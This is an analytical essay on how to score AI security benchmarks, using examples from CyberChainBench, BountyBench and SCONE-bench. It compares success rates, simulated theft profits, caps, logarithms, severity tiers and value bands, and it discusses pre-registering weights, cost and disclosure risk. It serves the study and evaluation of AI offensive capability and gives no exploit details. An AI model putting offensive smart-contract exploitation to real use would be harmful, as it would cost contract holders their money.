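If one model has the higher success rate and another has the higher weighted share, the second model's successes were worth more on average. *CyberChainBench* has several such conflicts. It reports each agent's total simulated profit on 200 contracts and its average profit ratio (the agent's profit divided by the original attacker's, capped at 1).

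| Model | Average profit ratio | Place | Total profit | Place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | 1 | $57.4 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | 2 | $25.3 million | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | 3 | $45.5 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4% | 4 | $24.2 million | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | 5 | $44.7 million | 3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.9% | 6 | $35.0 million | 4 |

GPT-5.4 has a much higher ratio than GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 took almost $10 million more. GLM-5.1 may have succeeded on contracts that held more money, or it may have taken more than the original attacker on some contracts, which the cap hides. Results for each contract would show which explanation is right.

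GPT-5.5 comes first on both measures, which is better evidence than a lead on only one. But both scores use the same successes, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and the model could still lose its lead under other weights. For example, suppose one model solves ten small tasks and the large task in the invented benchmark, and another solves all nine medium tasks. The first model leads by 11 tasks to nine and by $17,000 to $9,000. If the evaluator caps every task's value at $1,000, the second model leads in dollar value by $9,000 to $3,000.

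Averaging the two scores into one number can hide large differences between models. Model A has a success rate of 75% and a weighted share of 36%, for an average of 55.5%. Model B has 42.5% and 71.3%, for an average of 56.9%. The averages are almost identical, even though A solved nearly twice as many tasks and B earned nearly twice as much money.

The average of the success rate and the weighted share is also a weighted score. Giving them equal weight has the same effect as adding $750, the average task value, to the value of every task, which few people would choose to do deliberately. The winner also depends on how much weight each score gets, because Model A wins if the success rate counts for more than about 52% of the average.

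### Caps, logarithms and severity tiers

Another compromise is to shrink the largest values before adding them up. A **cap** replaces every value above a limit with that limit. A **logarithm** gives a task one more point for each tenfold increase in value. **Severity tiers** give all flaws in a class the same number of points.

The next table applies these methods to Models A and B. For the tiers, the small, medium and large tasks count as low, medium and critical flaws. The last column divides the leader's margin by that margin's standard error for new tasks. This calculation assumes that Model A solved every small and medium task that Model B solved.

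| Score | Model A | Model B | Leader | Effective number of tasks | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Success rate | 75.0% | 42.5% | A | 40 | 3.9 |
| Logarithm of dollar value | 73.1% | 43.7% | A | 39 | 3.3 |
| Lin and colleagues' points | 69.5% | 46.3% | A | 34 | 2.0 |
| Dollars, $1,000 cap | 67.5% | 46.3% | A | 23 | 1.9 |
| Conde and colleagues' points | 58.9% | 53.1% | A | 16 | 0.3 |
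| Dollars, $4,000 cap | 56.8% | 54.7% | A | 14 | 0.1 |
| Dollars, $5,000 cap | 54.0% | 57.0% | B | 11 | 0.1 |
| Dollars, no cap | 36.0% | 71.3% | B | 3.8 | 0.7 |

The models' order changes at a cap of $4,400, which is also the large task's break-even price. Near that point the lead is much smaller than its standard error, so these results give almost no evidence about which model would lead on new tasks. The methods that produce a clear leader are more precise because they give the large task little weight, which means they no longer measure dollar value.

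A cap is easy to explain, but the evaluator has to choose it. A common way to avoid picking a dollar figure is to set the cap at a percentile of the task values. On this benchmark the 95th percentile is $1,000, because only one of the 40 tasks is worth more, and Model A would win comfortably with that cap. The 99th percentile could be anywhere from $1,000 to $15,000, depending on how the software interpolates between the two largest values, so it could favour either model.

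Logarithms flatten the values most. The $15,000 task gets 4.2 points and each $200 task gets 2.3, so two small tasks outweigh the large one. The result also depends on the unit of money. If the evaluator measures values in thousands of dollars, a $200 task has a negative logarithm, and a model would lose points by solving it. Adding 1 to each value before taking the logarithm prevents this, but the ranking still depends on the unit. Model A wins when the unit is below about $1,660, such as one dollar or a thousand dollars, and Model B wins when it is larger, such as a million dollars.

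Severity tiers have a similar problem at their boundaries, where a difference of 0.1 in CVSS score can change which model leads. CVSS has about 100 possible scores, as Koscinski and colleagues note, and the tiers reduce them to a handful of point values. On Conde and colleagues' scale, a medium-severity flaw is worth 15 points and a low-severity flaw is worth 3. If the medium tasks have a CVSS score of 4.0, Model A leads by 162 points to 146. If they score 3.9, they count as low-severity and Model B leads by 98 to 90.

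### Separate success rates for each value band

Evaluators can avoid choosing weights by grouping the tasks into value bands and reporting a success rate for each:

| Value of task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under $1,000 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 6 of 9 (67%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| $10,000 or more | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

There is no overall winner, because Model A is ahead in the two lower bands and Model B is ahead in the highest. The table also shows that all the evidence about large tasks comes from a single result. The 95% Wilson intervals for the highest band run from 0% to 79% for Model A and from 21% to 100% for Model B, so they overlap widely.

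Bands that are too wide can hide differences. With one band for BountyBench's mlflow 0 patch and another for all other patches, the custom Claude 3.7 agent would lead the custom GPT-4.1 agent in both, even though the GPT-4.1 agent earned more from the second band. Narrower bands would reveal this difference, but each would contain fewer tasks.

Averaging the bands brings back the original problem. If each band counts equally, Model A averages 49% and Model B averages 61%, because the large task alone determines a third of the score. *SkillTester* (2026), a benchmark of add-on skills for AI agents, averages three groups of security checks this way. If one group has fewer checks than another, each of its checks affects the final score more.

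Bands based on difficulty give some idea of how an agent copes with complexity, but not of how it does on valuable targets. CyberChainBench asked GPT-5.4 to rate the difficulty of each case using a known exploit. A case was "easy" if someone could write the exploit in under 30 minutes and "hard" if it would take more than two hours. GPT-5.5 had an average profit ratio of 40% on easy cases, 51% on medium ones and 33% on hard ones, which suggests that the labels only roughly match what agents find difficult.

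### Does softening discard the losses that matter most?

A serious objection to all these methods is that they give very large thefts less influence because of their size, even though a few such thefts can cause most of the harm. The thefts in CyberChainBench's full set of 541 cases range from hundreds of dollars to $513 million, yet the capped profit ratio gives each the same maximum score. An agent that could repeat only the $513 million theft would score almost zero. That score would badly mislead anyone who, like Xiao and colleagues, wants to know how much money agents could take.

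A softened score is still useful if the evaluator is clear that it measures something different. A total that counts at most $4,000 per task should be called a "capped total", with the limit beside it, and not "money taken" or "economic impact". SkillTester, for example, explains that its score is a pass rate without severity weights, so readers should treat it as a measure of how consistently a skill passes the checks.

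Sometimes the cap reflects a real limit on losses. An insurer that pays at most $5,000 per incident would lose $10,800 from Model A's successes and $11,400 from Model B's. With a $4,000 limit, it would lose more from Model A's. The capped total is the right measure for the insurer because it equals what the insurer would lose. The software's owners would still care about the full $15,000.

The objection is therefore a strong argument against replacing the dollar total with a softened score, but only a weak argument against reporting both. If an evaluator wants a third score, value bands are probably the best choice, because they show results on the large tasks separately without letting those tasks determine the rest of the results.

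### What evaluators report now

Reporting earnings beside a success rate predates most of these security benchmarks. In February 2025, OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, which measured both how many freelance software jobs a model completed and how much those jobs paid. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes it as having more than 1,400 real Upwork jobs worth $1 million in total, which averages about $700 per job.

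*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* introduces a similar benchmark that uses estimated prices instead of actual payments. It reports an average price of about $306 for more than 1,100 tasks and a total value of roughly $1.6 million. These figures are inconsistent, because 1,100 tasks at $306 each would be worth only about $337,000. The $306 figure may be the median, with a few expensive jobs raising the mean to about $1,450. A list of the individual prices would show whether this is right.

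The next table compares security evaluations from 2025 and 2026. A blank cell makes no claim either way.

| Evaluation | Count or rate | Weighted score | Uncertainty of weighted score | Share held by top tasks | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (BountyBench) | Tasks solved | Bounty total | None for bounty totals | Readers can calculate it | Every task |
| Xiao and colleagues (SCONE-bench) | Contracts exploited | Simulated revenue | Trend across models only | Top two contracts: 92% | Highest revenue from each solved contract |
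| Lin and colleagues | Valid flaws | Severity points | | | |
| OpenAI (EVMbench) | Flaws found | Audit rewards | | | |
| *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* | Flaws found | None by value | Not applicable | Not applicable | Open data |
| Cheng and colleagues | Contracts exploited | Simulated revenue | | | |
| Conde and colleagues | Flaws found | Severity points | Standard deviation over three runs | | Each target system |
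| *CyberChainBench* | Average capped profit ratio | Simulated profit | | | Each difficulty level |
| *SkillTester* | Pass rate | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Three groups of checks |

Most of these evaluations report a weighted score beside a count or rate, so readers can see when the two conflict. The uncertainty in the weighted score is much harder to find. Conde and colleagues give the clearest estimate of it in the table, a standard deviation, but this covers only variation between runs, not the choice of flaws.

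A margin of error beside a dollar figure can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues subtract the cost of running each agent from its bounties. For Codex CLI with o3-high on Detect, they report a net gain of $3,596.74, plus or minus $1.89. The margin covers only uncertainty in the estimated running cost, not in the $3,720 bounty total, which came from five successes in 40 tasks. Even if all five had been worth the same amount, which would minimize the total's standard error, that error would be about $1,580 for new tasks.

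Unusually, Xiao and colleagues state how much of the value came from the top tasks. For some other evaluations, readers can calculate this share or an upper bound on it. The largest theft in CyberChainBench's full set accounts for a little under half of the $1.1 billion total, although the share may differ among the 200 cases used for the exploit tests. Conde and colleagues' three target systems contain 108 known flaws. If every flaw rates at least "low", a single critical flaw can account for at most 13.5% of the points, so one task can affect their severity score much less than it can affect a dollar total.

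System cards may give dollar scores little room, since the summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card doesn't mention SCONE-bench.

### A reporting template

A short table can hold everything a reader needs to interpret a weighted comparison, as shown below for Models A and B. The last two rows are invented to complete the example.

| Item | Models A and B |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 40, worth $30,000 in total |
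| Success rate | A: 30 of 40 (75%). B: 17 of 40 (42.5%) |
| Weighted total and share | A: $10,800 (36%). B: $21,400 (71%) |
| Paired difference in success rate | A leads by 32.5 points (95% interval: about 17 to 48) |
| Paired difference in weighted total | B leads by $10,600 (95% interval: from A ahead by $6,800 to B ahead by $42,400) |
| Interval method | Bootstrap over tasks; unreliable for the weighted total because one task dominates |
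| Top share | 50% |
| Effective number of tasks | 3.8 |
| Order without the largest task | A leads, $10,800 to $6,400 |
| Attempts allowed | One per task |
| Source and date of values | Bounties that software companies paid, in US dollars, recorded on 1 January 2026 |

A fair one-sentence summary would be that Model A solved more tasks, but Model B earned more because it solved the most valuable one. A headline that gave only Model B's $21,400 would be accurate but would omit the fact that matters most for interpreting the result, which is that Model B's lead came from a single task.

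The top share is a quick warning sign. Model B leads by 35% of the total value and the largest task holds 50%, so removing that task might reverse the order. The leave-one-out result confirms that it does.

The number of attempts affects how much improvement a chart shows between old and new models. Xiao and colleagues found that extra attempts raised revenue less for recent models than for models from a year earlier. A best-of-eight score therefore probably shows a smaller proportional improvement than a single-attempt score.

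The source of the task values can matter as much as the amounts. Three BountyBench tasks come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that gives 80% of each award to the researcher and 20% to the software project. Zhang and colleagues use the 20% as the value of the fix. For one of these tasks, django 0, that value is $541, which helps determine whether GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1 ranks fifth. Because the $541 is a fixed share of the award, it is weak evidence of how difficult or important the repair was.

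For simulated thefts, the source should include the exchange rates and the point in the blockchain's history where the test begins. Xiao and colleagues take their rates from CoinGecko, a price-tracking service. CyberChainBench uses prices from exchanges on the blockchain and excludes cases whose profit it can't calculate. Two evaluators could therefore assign different values to the same theft, or one could leave it out.

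### Fixing the weights in advance

If two models each solved a task that the other failed, an evaluator can use positive weights to rank either one first by giving enough weight to a task that only that model solved. An evaluator who has seen the results could choose a $4,000 cap to favour Model A or a $5,000 cap to favour Model B, and either cap would look reasonable to a reader who never saw the other.

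Even an honest evaluator might try several weightings, find that one gives a surprising winner, and look harder for problems with it than with the others. Publishing the weights, caps and band boundaries before running any model keeps the results from influencing those choices. Evaluators can still try other weights afterwards, as long as they label those results as additional checks.

Although evaluators can't choose the amounts stolen in simulated thefts in advance, they can choose the rules for calculating them, including the starting balances, exchange rates, time limit and number of attempts.

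Open-ended tests raise a harder problem, because an agent may find a real flaw that isn't on the list. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review unmatched reports, add any real flaws to the list and rescore the agents. This makes the list more accurate, but experts then rate a flaw's severity after an agent has found it, which could bias the rating. They could reduce this risk by using a points scale chosen before the test and rating the flaw without knowing which agent reported it. Every agent's earlier reports would also need rescoring, or the agent that prompted the review would have an unfair advantage.

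Evaluators will sometimes discover mistakes in prices later. Even if they committed to the prices in advance, they should correct the mistakes, publish the scores under both the original and corrected prices, and explain the change.

### Costs and sensitive data

Evaluators can fill in most of the template from results they already have, but repeated runs are expensive. Zhang and colleagues stopped at three attempts per task because of the cost, and Conde and colleagues warn that many repetitions are often unaffordable.

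In CyberChainBench, an exploit attempt costs an average of $2.39 with GPT-5.5 and $14.92 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. One run on all 200 cases therefore costs about $480 with GPT-5.5 and $3,000 with Gemini, and four more runs would add about $1,900 and $12,000. Twenty extra attempts at only the most valuable case would cost about $50 and $300, if that case costs the average amount per attempt. When a total depends on one task, these extra attempts are a very cheap way to find out whether a success was lucky. The evaluator should give every model the same number of extra attempts and average the results.

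Testing on fewer tasks also saves money. Conde and colleagues suggest choosing a smaller set whose scores closely tracked those of the full benchmark in past runs. This works for measures such as the F-score, but it could fail for a heavy-tailed dollar total. The most valuable task alone might track the total almost perfectly, so the method could select that task and little else.

Publishing detailed results for every task can help attackers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the added risk is small and that openness lets others reproduce the work. Xiao and colleagues say that attackers already have strong financial reasons to build such tools, so publication mainly helps defenders. These arguments are fairly convincing for old flaws that are already public, but much weaker for flaws in contracts that still hold money. Xiao and colleagues found two such flaws, and an attacker exploited one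 of them four days after their agent discovered it.

Evaluators can make a weighted score checkable without publishing any attack code. A table listing each task's value and each model's result, with anonymous task labels, is enough to recalculate almost everything in the template. On a public blockchain, an exact value might reveal which contract a label refers to, so the evaluator may need to round the values or delay publication until the money is safe.

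Anonymous labels prevent outsiders from checking whether a task is valid. OpenZeppelin could dispute particular flaws listed in EVMbench only because it could examine the code behind them. If the details of a valuable task must stay secret, an independent reviewer should inspect the task privately, because an error there would distort the total score most.
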